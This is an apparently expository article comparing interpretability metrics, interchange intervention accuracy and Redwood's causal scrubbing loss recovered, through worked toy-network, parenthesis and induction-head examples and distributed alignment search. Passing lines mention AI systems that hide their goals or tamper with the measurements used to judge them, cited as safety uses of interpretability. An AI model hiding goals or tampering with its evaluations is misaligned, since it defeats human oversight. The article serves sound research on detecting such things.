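IIA therefore has no fixed baseline. The baseline depends on how often the swaps should change the answer, which depends on the program and the inputs. An IIA of 80% might be excellent for a variable that changes the answer on most swaps but worthless for one that rarely does. When Geiger and colleagues compared locations inside BERT, they avoided this problem by calculating success rates only from swaps that change the answer.

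A low IIA is also ambiguous, because the program may be wrong or the researchers may have looked for its variables in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong alignments can miss a causal structure that exists.

### Loss recovered

Redwood usually wants to explain why a network has a low loss. The loss in its experiments is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.001 gives 6.9, so confident mistakes produce a very high loss.

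The score compares three average losses:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model loss)

The model loss is the intact network's loss, and the scrubbed loss is the network's average loss after causal scrubbing. To get the shuffled loss, researchers keep the network's outputs but pair them with the labels of other, randomly chosen inputs. If the shuffled loss is 2.0, the model loss is 0.4 and the scrubbed loss is 0.8, the score is (2.0 − 0.8) / (2.0 − 0.4) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 75%.

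Two trivial hypotheses mark the ends of the scale. Claiming only that the network's output matters as a whole scores 100%, because this hypothesis allows no swap that could hurt performance. Claiming that the output is unrelated to the label scores 0%, because scrubbing then amounts to shuffling the labels.

Shuffling usually gives a higher loss than a sensible guess made without seeing the input, because the network's predictions stay just as confident but no longer match the inputs. Redwood's team chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular predictions, not why it does better than a cautious guess.

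The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true percentage. With the same baselines, a scrubbed loss of 2.4 gives −25%, and a scrubbed loss of 0.3 gives 106%. Scores above 100% are possible because breaking correlations sometimes improves a network. The team describes the score as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and doesn't attach much meaning to it as a fraction.

The two methods can score the same hypothesis about the toy network very differently. For simplicity, let the loss be the share of wrong answers. When A holds the larger number, scrubbing the hypothesis produces a wrong answer 19.2% of the time, the same failure rate as in the Stanford test. The intact network makes no mistakes, and the answer is true for 84% of the inputs, so shuffling the labels gives 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 26.9% wrong answers. The loss recovered is therefore (26.9 − 19.2) / 26.9, or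 about 29%, while the IIA is 80.8%. Most of the gap arises because loss recovered is zero when scrubbing does as badly as shuffling the labels, whereas IIA is zero only when every answer is wrong.

### Averages and individual inputs

The Stanford formula compares the network with the program on each swap and then summarises the comparisons. Redwood reverses the order, averaging the losses of the intact and scrubbed networks separately and then comparing the averages.

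Suppose a network answers four yes-or-no questions and gets only the first two right, while its scrubbed version gets only the other two right. Both have an accuracy of 50%, so comparing their averages shows no difference, even though they disagree on every question. Comparing their answers one question at a time would give an agreement score of 0%.

Redwood's team chose averages because some of what a network does may be noise, and an explanation that had to reproduce every output would have to explain the noise too. Their example is an untrained network with random weights. It does nothing interesting, but it still gives a particular output for every input, and an explanation scored on individual outputs would have to account for each one.

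Comparing individual outputs would also penalise some correct hypotheses. Suppose the toy network gives "true" a probability of 0.95 on (5, 6, 7) and 0.85 on (8, 0, 4). The hypothesis does not explain this difference, so causal scrubbing may swap the two outputs. The swap changes each output by 0.10 but leaves the average loss the same.

A reader of Redwood's work objected that a hypothesis can seem perfect even when the scrubbed network's outputs differ from the original's. In the reader's example, a network has learned the sine curve, and a researcher tests it on points where the right answer is 0. A scrubbed network that outputs the cosine curve would have the same average squared error over whole cycles, even though the two curves differ almost everywhere. The reader suggested comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input, which would also work on unlabeled data, but doubted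 that this flaw was the most urgent problem.

Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. The swapped probabilities above do not matter for explaining why a network does well on average, but predicting what it will do with a particular loan application requires an explanation that holds for that application.

IIA can also miss changes in the model's output, because it usually counts only which answer scores highest. If a swap lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.51, the IIA stays the same, while the loss on that input rises from 0.01 to 0.67.

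Neither score reveals rare failures well. In the earlier example with losses of 2.0 and 0.4, suppose the scrubbed network does as well as the intact one except on one input in 10,000, where its loss is higher by 10. The average loss rises by 0.001, and the loss recovered is 99.9%. IIA has the same weakness when researchers estimate it from a random sample, because a sample of 1,000 inputs has only about a one in ten chance of containing such an input. If a network misbehaves only in unusual circumstances, an explanation could therefore omit the misbehaviour and still score almost perfectly.

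### Redwood's parenthesis network

Redwood's first test case was its small transformer for checking parentheses, which has three layers with two attention heads each. The team used random strings, on which the network is right 99.99% of the time and has a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30. Each result comes from 2,000 scrubbed inputs.

A string is balanced if it has as many open as closed parentheses and if, reading from the right, the open ones never outnumber the closed ones. The team's hypothesis had three parts:

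1. Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an open parenthesis. The other checks that the open parentheses never get ahead.
2. The first two heads rely on what an earlier head has written at the first position, where it records the proportion of open parentheses.
3. The last head looks at every position for a place where the open parentheses get ahead.

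Redwood Research reports these scores:

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the claims get more specific, because each new detail permits more swaps, often several layers deep. Redwood Research concludes that the claims are "reasonably, but not completely, accurate". The final loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of the loss from testing claims 1 and 2 together and the loss from testing claims 1 and 3 together.

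Some of the experiments behind this table show that the scores are hard to interpret. The team's first version of claim 1 left out the check for an open parenthesis at the start and recovered 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but the researchers note that they couldn't have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The incomplete description usually gives the same result as the complete one, so the swaps it wrongly permits rarely hurt the model's performance.

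They also tested a version of claim 2 that assumes the output of the earlier head, which supposedly measures the proportion, doesn't matter. In this test they replaced the head's output with its output on a random string. The score was still 84%, only four points from the score of the hypothesis in which this head supplies the crucial information.

The result for claim 3 was more troubling, because making the claim more specific should have made it harder to satisfy but instead raised its score. The head has to combine evidence from up to 40 positions, and a false alarm at any one of them is enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". An early version of the claim recovered 77%. A later version, which split the information at each position into several pieces and took each piece from a different string, recovered 84%.

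This is probably because mixing the pieces diluted the false alarms. The researchers don't think the improvement was legitimate. If the pieces can come from different strings, they can also all come from the same one, and that brings the score back to 77%. They suggest letting an adversary demand such changes, so that a hypothesis can't benefit from lucky mixing. The 84% in the table has a sounder basis because the researchers got it by correcting their description of how the earlier head spreads its attention.

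### Worse than a constant guess

The scrubbed network's final loss of 1.22 is also worse than a program could get by ignoring the string, as the team acknowledged in a comment on its results. Because 26% of the random strings are balanced, a program that always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of about 0.57. This program would score 87% on Redwood's scale, and only the broadest claim in the table clearly does better.

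The percentages depend on which baseline counts as 0%. If it were a constant guess instead of shuffled labels, the 93% would become roughly 50%, and the 72% would fall below −100%.

The team replied that the results were still meaningful. The scrubbed network is as confident as the original, so each mistake is penalized heavily, and adjusting its confidence afterwards would probably make it much better than a constant guess. Accuracy partly supports this. With claims 1 and 2, one version of the scrubbed network got 87% of the strings right, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. But the team agreed that it should have reported the comparison. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without extensive justification.

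### Redwood's experiment on induction heads

The second test case was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Its induction heads should help it predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs" in a text that has already mentioned the Dursleys.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then copies values from the tokens that match best. In the usual account, a first-layer head records at each token which token came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a token that came after an earlier "urs", finds "ley", and copies it. The queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and the keys only on that first-layer head.

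*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on text where induction is likely to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and replacing the outputs of its two induction heads with their outputs on another text raised it to 0.213. The team set 0.213 as 0% explained and 0.160 as 100%, so the percentages measure how much the hypothesis explains about the induction heads, not the whole model. They shouldn't be compared directly with the parenthesis results.

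Testing each part of the account separately recovered 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. Testing all three together recovered 35%. The team then changed the hypothesis step by step:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 35% |
| The induction heads also use the typical, context-independent effect of all first-layer heads on the current or previous token | 62% |
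| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads (the one that looks back and three that attend to repeats of the current token) also work without any swaps | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but for the queries, the three heads for repeated tokens act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| A simple rule also covers some cases where the head that looks back attends elsewhere | 89% |

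The researchers deliberately accepted a drop from 91% to 86% in exchange for a more specific hypothesis. Leaving four heads alone reliably keeps the loss low but explains little about what they do. A higher score is therefore not always better, and the method has no rule for how much added specificity justifies a five-point drop.

Redwood Research believes that it would have been much harder to reach such a precise hypothesis with only ad hoc tests. The experiment supports this, since each score showed the team whether a change had helped. It is less clear that the first score refuted the usual account. When the team described the test to some of the researchers who had first studied induction heads in detail, those researchers guessed the result roughly correctly, so they had presumably meant their account as a simplification.

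The model is also tiny, and the team selected words for which induction is often useful. When the team included all words, the scores were lower.

### The dispute over what the numbers mean

Within a few months, Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers, wrote in a comment under the main post that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He said the tests of the induction and parenthesis hypotheses gave "numbers like 20% and 50%", and he didn't know whether these were good or bad.

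Shlegeris's figures don't match the published ones. The lowest published score for a full hypothesis is 35% for induction and 72% for parentheses, and the final scores are much higher. He doesn't say which experiments he meant, and nobody discusses the difference in the replies. His comment is therefore better evidence of how uncertain he had become than of how well the explanations did.

His uncertainty doesn't depend on the exact figures. He thought a score of about 95% would have made it reasonable to call an explanation basically correct. With lower scores, he thought the explanations might still be good enough for making AI systems safe, or too incomplete to be useful for that. Nobody had worked out how the value of an explanation changes as it becomes less complete.

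Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by what they help people do, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms it might be using. Researchers would still use causal scrubbing to search for good explanations, but they would judge whether the project had worked by success on such tasks. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by whether they can write something sensible.

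One reason to agree is that such a task determines which omissions are serious. Losing 14% of the induction effect may not matter to someone who wants to know roughly which heads are involved, but it may matter a lot to someone who wants to predict every output. However, a task tests only the parts of the explanation it uses, so researchers might fool a network by using one correct detail of an otherwise wrong explanation. The tasks that matter most for safety, such as recognising a model that hides its goals, are also hard to practise because researchers may have no confirmed cases.

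Other readers had the opposite worry. One liked the method but thought it might be too strict about what counts as a real circuit. If so, a low score wouldn't necessarily refute an explanation, because a circuit can be real and important without accounting for everything that affects the loss.

In a later review of the work, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure, "by a pretty large margin", of how much of a behaviour someone had explained. But he now doubted that researchers could produce very faithful explanations of any network beyond toy examples, and he thought nobody had ever done so. Measuring faithfulness therefore no longer seemed very important to him. By then, Redwood had stopped working on interpretability.

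By then, he recommended downstream tasks instead of faithfulness scores. His examples include weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, and detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

One commenter asked whether Shlegeris was equally pessimistic about sparse circuits without labels, such as those ACDC finds, which could still be useful for a downstream task. Another answered that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand. This second commenter had no strong view on unlabelled circuits and thought the answer would depend on the architecture and on how small the circuit had to be. So the disagreement was partly about what an explanation must contain before its faithfulness score matters.

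### Tests in place of a single score

Another response to the same problem is to replace the percentage with a set of statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The paper applies them to six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

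The handmade circuits show what the result looks like when the explanation is known to be true, which neither IIA nor loss recovered can show by itself. But these circuits may be much tidier than anything a network learns, so a discovered circuit that scores lower isn't necessarily wrong.

Recent studies still choose their own standards. In 2026, He and colleagues set a 90% threshold for their recurrent networks, which is similar to requiring a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Li and Subramani, also in 2026, used the circuits for other tasks as their baseline.

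## Which parts of a network a hypothesis can name

Any score depends on how the researchers divided the network into parts. If the information a variable stands for is spread across many neurons, a correct hypothesis will score badly when researchers test one neuron at a time. Researchers at Redwood and Stanford both came to allow hypotheses about parts that don't appear in the network's code. The Redwood group rewrites the network by hand until it has the parts they need, while the Stanford group learns the parts with gradient descent.

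### Rewriting the network by hand

An extensional rewrite replaces a computational graph with another that gives the same output on every input, which is all that Redwood requires of the graph G. Besides the simple rewrites that Chan and colleagues mention, such as splitting a sum into terms, Redwood's team uses more elaborate ones:

- If two later components use a head's output for different purposes, G can contain two copies of the head, with a separate claim about each.
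- An attention head's queries, keys and values can each get their own copy of everything that feeds into them. The separate scores for the three in the induction experiment relied on this.
- An activation can become the sum of a part that matters and a remainder.
- An MLP can become the sum of a formula and its error, f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x)).

Suppose a component outputs two numbers and a researcher believes that only their average matters. If the output is (4, 2), G represents it as the average plus a remainder, (3, 3) + (1, −1). On another input the output is (1, 7), which G represents as (4, 4) + (−3, 3). The hypothesis allows the remainder to come from the other input, so the component's output becomes (3, 3) + (−3, 3) = (0, 6). The average is still 3, so if the rest of the network uses only the average, the network's output doesn't change.

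The last rewrite on the list lets a researcher test a formula for what a component computes by splitting the component's output into the formula's prediction and an error. The split is exact for any formula, because the error includes whatever the formula misses. If the MLP outputs 10.2 where the formula predicts 10, the error is 0.2. Causal scrubbing keeps the 10 and takes the error from another input, say −0.3, which gives 9.7. Swapping the errors does little harm when the formula is good, because they are small, but performance drops when they carry information the network needs.

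This also helps with quantities, which the basic algorithm handles badly because it swaps activations only when their variables are exactly equal. In the parenthesis network, Redwood's team used a formula for the head that seems to record the proportion of open parentheses. The loss was 0.53 with the formula and 0.55 without it, each with a standard error of 0.04. The difference is smaller than the standard errors, so the test shows only that the formula did no measurable harm.

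Some rewrites explain nothing, such as one that replaces the whole network with a lookup table of the answer for every input. If the behaviour to explain is the loss and the network is always right, the graph could be the constant zero. Redwood accepts this because it designed causal scrubbing to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not to ensure that it describes a mechanism.

Free rewriting causes a more practical problem when two people rewrite the same network differently. Redwood's idea of letting an adversary challenge a hypothesis requires combining both sides' claims into one hypothesis. If their graphs have different shapes, this may be impossible. ARC had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

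### Neurons that carry two features

A neuron is polysemantic if it takes part in representing more than one concept. Suppose a network should output x₁² + x₂², but has only one neuron between its inputs and its output. The neuron holds x₁ + x₂, and the network squares it:

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The last term is interference between the two features. On the input (3, 0) the output is 9, which is right, but on (3, 1) it is 16 instead of 10. If both numbers are usually zero, they rarely interfere, and sharing the neuron causes little error.

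It would be wrong to claim that this neuron represents x₁ or that it represents x₂. Redwood handles such cases by multiplying out the formula, so that G has a node for each of the three terms. The hypothesis is then that the first two terms explain the network's success and that the third term, the interference, is noise.

Causal scrubbing therefore takes the interference from a random input. On the input (3, 1), the network might receive an interference of 0 and give the right answer, while on (3, 0) it might receive 6 and give 15. The errors occur on different inputs, but their average size is the same, so the hypothesis recovers all of the loss.

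The hypothesis could have failed this test if a later part of the network had corrected for interference when both numbers were nonzero, because shuffling the interference would have broken the correction and raised the loss. A good score is evidence that the network leaves the errors uncorrected.

The explanation has to be as large as the network would be if every feature had its own neurons. Redwood doubts that anyone could avoid this. The researcher also has to know the features in advance, because causal scrubbing can test a proposed list of features but can't find one. The score also depends on how the researcher writes the algebra. Splitting the interference into two terms and drawing them from different inputs makes the errors partly cancel, which improves the score without making the explanation any better.

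### Merging small parts into larger ones

*Causal Abstraction* instead approaches the choice of parts by describing how to turn a detailed model into a simple one. Simplifying the earlier example network, which finds the larger of two positive numbers, uses all three of the paper's operations. The network's three neurons hold x − y, y − x (each replaced by zero if negative) and x + y, and the output is half their sum.

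1. Marginalisation removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Without the third neuron, the output is half of (first neuron + second neuron + x + y).
2. Variable merge turns a group of variables into one. The first two neurons become a single variable whose value is a pair, such as (5, 0) when x is 7 and y is 2.
3. Value merge treats several values as the same. The pair shrinks to a yes or a no, depending on whether x is larger than y, and the output is x for "yes" and y for "no".

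The first two operations are fairly safe here, but the third needs care. The final program is right on every input, but a swap shows that it isn't an abstraction of the network, although the paper presents it as one. Take (7, 2) as the base input and (9, 1) as the source. The first number is larger in both, so the program still outputs 7 after the swap. But the pair copied into the network is (8, 0), and the network outputs (8 + 0 + 7 + 2)/2 = 8.5. The network uses the size of the difference as well as its sign, and the program's yes-or-no value leaves out the size.

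Values can be merged safely if they all have the same effect. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too, so "red" is the right level of detail.

*Causal Abstraction* also requires parts to behave like variables that can be set separately. Setting two different parts must give the same result in either order, and setting the same part twice must have the same effect as the second setting alone. The digits of a number pass this test. Changing the tens digit of 352 to 7 and the units digit to 9 gives 379 in either order, and changing the tens digit to 7 and then to 1 gives 312, the same as changing it directly to 1. An operation that flips a value between 0 and 1 fails, because flipping twice is not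 the same as flipping once.

A hypothesis can name single neurons, whole attention heads, or orthogonal directions in an activation vector. Researchers can therefore describe the same activations in different coordinates, as long as they can recover the originals exactly.

### Learning the parts

The first Stanford experiments matched a program's variables to whole vectors or sets of neurons. For a program with two variables, even a layer of 16 neurons allows 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, alignments, because each neuron can belong to the first variable, the second or neither. If both variables are spread across the same neurons, all of these alignments may be wrong.

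In their 2023 paper on finding alignments, Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons hold

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
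| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ represents x₁ and h₂ represents x₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping x₁ makes the program output true. Swapping h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs false. This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of h₁ that fails, but it rules out an exact match.

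The weights of this network rotate the input by 20 degrees. Rotating the neurons back gives two new coordinates:

- c₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- c₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

These equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we swap c₁ in the same example, the coordinates become (1, 1). Converting them back to neuron values gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs true. Every other swap also works. Interchange intervention training removed a similar mismatch in the earlier example by changing the network, whereas here we change only the description of it.

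Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a vector of activations, such as the output of a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable of the program should get.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect the vector but doesn't change lengths or angles.
3. Run the network on a base input and on a source input for each variable, and multiply each resulting vector by R.
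4. In the base input's rotated vector, replace each variable's coordinates with those from its source input. Leave the remaining coordinates alone.
5. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its run with the new vector.
6. Make the same swap in the program, and adjust R so that the network's output moves closer to the program's.

Let h_b be the vector on the base input and h₁ to h_k the vectors on the k source inputs. Steps 3 to 5 give the new vector

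h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh₁ + … + P_kRh_k)

where Pⱼ keeps the coordinates of variable j and sets the others to zero, and P₀ keeps the coordinates that belong to no variable. The loss is

Σ CE(network's output with h*, program's output after the same swap)

The sum runs over combinations of base and source inputs, and CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right answer. This is the loss from interchange intervention training, but gradient descent changes only R and leaves the network's weights fixed.

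### What the learned parts showed

Geiger and colleagues used such a rotation in the network's first layer to reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on the task of comparing two pairs of objects. The closest alignment that used separate neurons reached 73%, and a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60%. Chance on this task is 50%.

The method still depends on choosing the right layer. In a 16-neuron version of the network, the rotation reached 100% in the first layer but only 57% in the second and 50% in the third, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. The published figures are the best of three attempts, measured on the data that the researchers used to learn the rotation.

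A second rotation inside the first shows whether a learned part has parts of its own. The researchers searched the coordinates that represent "the first pair matches" for a record of which object came first. The accuracy was 51%, so these coordinates seem to hold the comparison rather than the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The program had one variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. The IIA was 100% when each variable was assigned 256 of the 768 coordinates in a vector from layer 9. But the coordinates for entailment split almost perfectly (98%) into one set that identified the first word and another that identified the second.

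So the network may not have computed the relation at that point. It may only have been storing both words, which together determine the relation, so swapping both has the same effect as swapping the relation. Geiger and colleagues call this a "data structure". An IIA of 100% had not distinguished these two possibilities.

The researcher still has to choose the number of coordinates for each variable, which means repeating the search for different sizes. *Interpretability at Scale*, the paper on the language model Alpaca, presents a search that learns these sizes. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source input, and gradient descent adjusts these weights together with the rotation. The compute required grows only with the number of variables, whereas in the original search it grows with the number of coordinates times the number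 of variables. The new search therefore needs much less compute for models with thousands of coordinates per vector.

### Whether a rewritten graph still describes the network

The parts that Stanford's method learns are at least functions of the network's activations, whereas Redwood's rewritten graphs only have to preserve the network's outputs. In an online discussion comparing the methods, two people disagreed about whether a hypothesis about a rewritten graph is still about the original network.

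One person who had worked with causal scrubbing saw no reason to treat the usual layout of a network as special. Attention heads are units in the code, but they may not be the right units for an explanation. This person also thought that copying nodes made hypotheses more expressive by allowing claims such as "this head matters only to that later head".

The other agreed about copying nodes but not about rewriting in general. Allowing any extensional rewrite lets people state more hypotheses, but one can no longer read those hypotheses as precise claims about the original computation. There might also be no single correct layout for that computation, which would make it unclear what counts as a rewrite.

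The first person accepted that there may be no correct layout. They still saw graphs as useful for showing what causes what and for dividing a problem into smaller pieces, but thought a hypothesis is perhaps better understood as a prediction about behaviour. They did think some uses would need limits on rewrites. Suppose an AI system predicts the readings of several sensors that guard a diamond, and researchers want to know whether it expects good readings because it thinks the diamond is safe. They might want to rely on the system representing the diamond once, with every sensor prediction depending on that representation. If a rewrite gives each sensor its own copy, the graph no longer shows this shared dependence.

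The disagreement seems smaller if we distinguish between kinds of rewrite. Splitting an output into a direction and a remainder creates nodes that we can compute from the network's real activations, so a claim about them is a claim about the network. A lookup table has no such connection to what the network does between input and output. But even requiring every new node to come from real activations would not exclude all false explanations.

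### When the translation does the work

Suppose a network receives a number from 0 to 3, copies it into a neuron, and outputs true if the neuron is above 1.5. Someone proposes a stranger program with two variables. U is true if the number is odd, V is true if the number is 1 or 2, and the program outputs true if exactly one of U and V is true.

| Number | U (odd) | V (1 or 2) | Program | Network |
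|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | True | True | False | False |
| 2 | False | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | False | True | True |

Each value of the neuron has its own pair of U and V, so we can use the table to translate in both directions. To swap U with 0 as the base and 3 as the source, we look up "odd, and not 1 or 2". This is the pair for 3, so we set the neuron to 3, and the network outputs true, as the program does.

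Every swap works, because every pair belongs to a real number and the program is right about all of them. The IIA is therefore 100%, even though the network never checks whether anything is odd. Redwood's test also accepts the program if G contains nodes for U and V and another node that looks up the neuron's value, since this graph has the same outputs as the network.

The same trick works for almost any program that gets the right answers, provided that every input gives the layer a different activation and that every combination of the program's variables and the leftover information occurs on some input. Every swap then produces the activation of a real input, so we learn nothing about how the network uses that activation. *Causal Abstraction* treats the choice of parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, but swaps at such a layer can't refute it if the translation is unrestricted.

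Distributed alignment search avoids this example because rotating a single neuron can't split it into two coordinates. Much of the test's strength therefore comes from allowing only rotations. But networks may represent some things in ways that no rotation can separate. *Causal Abstraction* mentions "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as an apparent case, and deliberately does not assume that rotations are enough.

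Geiger and colleagues noted that their method would also work with non-linear maps, although it would be harder to run efficiently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of the search that replaces the rotation with a learned invertible function and uses separate coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

Even a search limited to rotations can adjust 294,528 numbers when there are 768 coordinates, compared with 120 when there are 16. Geiger and colleagues tested how much such a search can achieve by chance, using untrained networks with random weights that solved the task only half the time. The search couldn't raise the IIA at all in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 numbers of the input.

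The researchers concluded that the method can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That holds for the small networks, but the search made a wide, untrained network look as if it partly followed the program. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a wide layer is therefore hard to interpret without the IIA for an untrained network of the same size.

### Swapping a direction that the network doesn't use

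A rotation can also mislead in a trained network with only two neurons. Suppose a feature x is either 1 or −1. The first neuron holds x, but no later part of the network uses that neuron. The second neuron is 0 on every input. The network outputs x plus twice the second neuron's value, and it gets this x by a route that bypasses both neurons.

On every real input the output is x, and these two neurons contribute nothing. If we swap both, the second neuron is still 0 and the output doesn't change. The claim that the network reads x from this layer is false.

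Now suppose we swap only the average of the two neurons and keep the remainder, as in the earlier example. For x = −1 the neurons are (−1, 0), so their average is −0.5 and the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5). For x = 1 the average is 0.5. Swapping this average into the run on x = −1 gives (0, 1), and the output is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. The opposite swap gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. Every swap has exactly the effect the false claim implies, so the IIA is 100%.

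Of the two neurons, only the first contains information about x, and only the second can affect the output. Swapping their average connects the two and puts the network into a state that no input produces. Searching for the rotation with the lowest loss doesn't rule this one out.

Causal scrubbing does somewhat better here, because the hypothesis also has to cover the separate route. If the hypothesis is that only the average matters, scrubbing replaces both the remainder and the x on the separate route with values from random inputs, and the output has the wrong sign a quarter of the time.

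A hypothesis can sometimes correctly name a direction that includes an unused neuron. Suppose instead that both neurons hold x and the output equals the second. The first neuron is still unused, but swapping the average now changes both neurons to the source's x, and the network does read x from this layer. We can distinguish this network from the previous one by swapping the whole layer, which changes the output only in the new network. In a larger network the result is harder to interpret, because a whole layer also carries many other variables. The base and source inputs would have to agree on those for the comparison to be fair.

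## Where the two methods disagree about which explanations are correct

Even when researchers agree on how to divide a network into parts, the Stanford test and causal scrubbing each accept some explanations that the other rejects. Both also accept some false explanations.

### Opposite verdicts on the toy network

Suppose the toy network works exactly as Redwood's hypothesis implies. The inputs are again random digits, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The table gives the scores of three other explanations of this network.

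| Explanation | Agreement after swapping A | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each store the whole input, and D works out the answer from A's copy | 80.8% | 100% |
| A and B make their checks, and D is true when neither passes | 0% | 100% |
| A checks the first number, and the network also checks the second number somewhere | 100% | 29% |

Causal scrubbing always accepts an explanation in which every node stores the whole input, even though such an explanation explains almost nothing. The method may replace a component's activation only with its activation on an input that gives the matching node in the explanation the same value. Here that value is the whole input, so the replacement must come from the same input. The only other swap allowed is replacing the network's final output with its output on another input that has the same answer, which doesn't lower average performance.

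The Stanford test catches the mistake because a swap makes the copies differ. With (1, 2, 9) as the base input and (0, 8, 0) as the source, the program finds an 8 in A's copy and outputs true. In the network, the source's first number is 0, so A's activation still means "no". B still finds a 2, so the network outputs false.

The Stanford test also accepts a trivial explanation, a program that copies the network node for node. But that program has to reproduce everything the network does, while the program that stores the input needs no information about the network.

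Redwood's researchers didn't know how to reward specific explanations, but they considered limiting how much a hypothesis could reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. In the toy network, for example, the original hypothesis leaves the nine numbers at the starts of the paths as random as nine independent digits, with about 30 bits of entropy (one bit is the entropy of a fair coin flip). Under the hypothesis that every node stores the whole input, all nine numbers come from a single input, so only about 10 bits are left.

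The explanation that inverts D fails the Stanford test on every input, with or without a swap. Causal scrubbing can't detect the error because it uses the program only to sort inputs into groups, and exchanging "true" and "false" leaves the groups the same. This is partly convenient, because the program can output a yes or a no even if the behaviour to explain is a continuous loss. But it also means that someone should run the program on a few ordinary inputs before trusting a good causal scrubbing score.

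The explanation that covers only A is true but incomplete. The Stanford program can compute the second check directly from the input, but causal scrubbing treats B as unimportant and gives it a random activation, so 19.2% of the answers are wrong. A researcher can avoid this by rewriting the network's graph so that B is part of D. The low score therefore comes from how the researcher wrote the explanation, not from A.

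### Swaps that only a tree allows

Treeification lets causal scrubbing create combinations of activations that no ordinary interchange intervention can produce. For a case where this changes the verdict, take a network whose input X is a single digit:

- P = X
- Q = X − P, which is always 0
- The network adds P and Q and outputs whether the sum is even or odd. If the sum is below 0 or above 9, it outputs "error".

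The program records only whether numbers are even or odd. P' is "even" if X is even and "odd" if X is odd. Q' is "match" if X and P' are both even or both odd. The program outputs P' if Q' is "match", and the opposite of P' otherwise.

This program passes every Stanford swap, including swaps of P and Q at the same time. If the swap replaces only P, Q becomes the base digit minus P's new value, so the sum of P and Q is still the base digit. For example, with 3 as the base input and 8 as the source for P, Q becomes 3 − 8 = −5 and the sum is 8 − 5 = 3, so the network outputs "odd". In the program, P' is "even" and Q' is no longer "match", so the program also outputs "odd". If the swap also replaces Q, Q becomes 0 and the sum is the digit in P.

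Causal scrubbing uses two copies of P, one feeding into the output and one feeding into Q. Suppose the reference input is 2. The output's copy of P comes from another even input, say 8. Q' is "match" on every input, so the algorithm can pick any digit for Q, say 9, and it then takes Q's copy of P from another odd input, say 1. Q is now 9 − 1 = 8, the sum is 16, and the network outputs "error", as it does in 32% of scrubbed runs.

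Which test is right depends on what the explanation is for. The program predicts the network's answer on every real input and after every swap in the original graph. But it also implies that all that matters about P is whether it is even, which is false. The exact value of P affects both Q and the output, and the two effects cancel only because Q and the output receive the same P.

### Five nodes that take a vote

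The early Stanford experiments, which changed one variable at a time, had a weakness that causal scrubbing never had. A network with five intermediate nodes is enough to show it.

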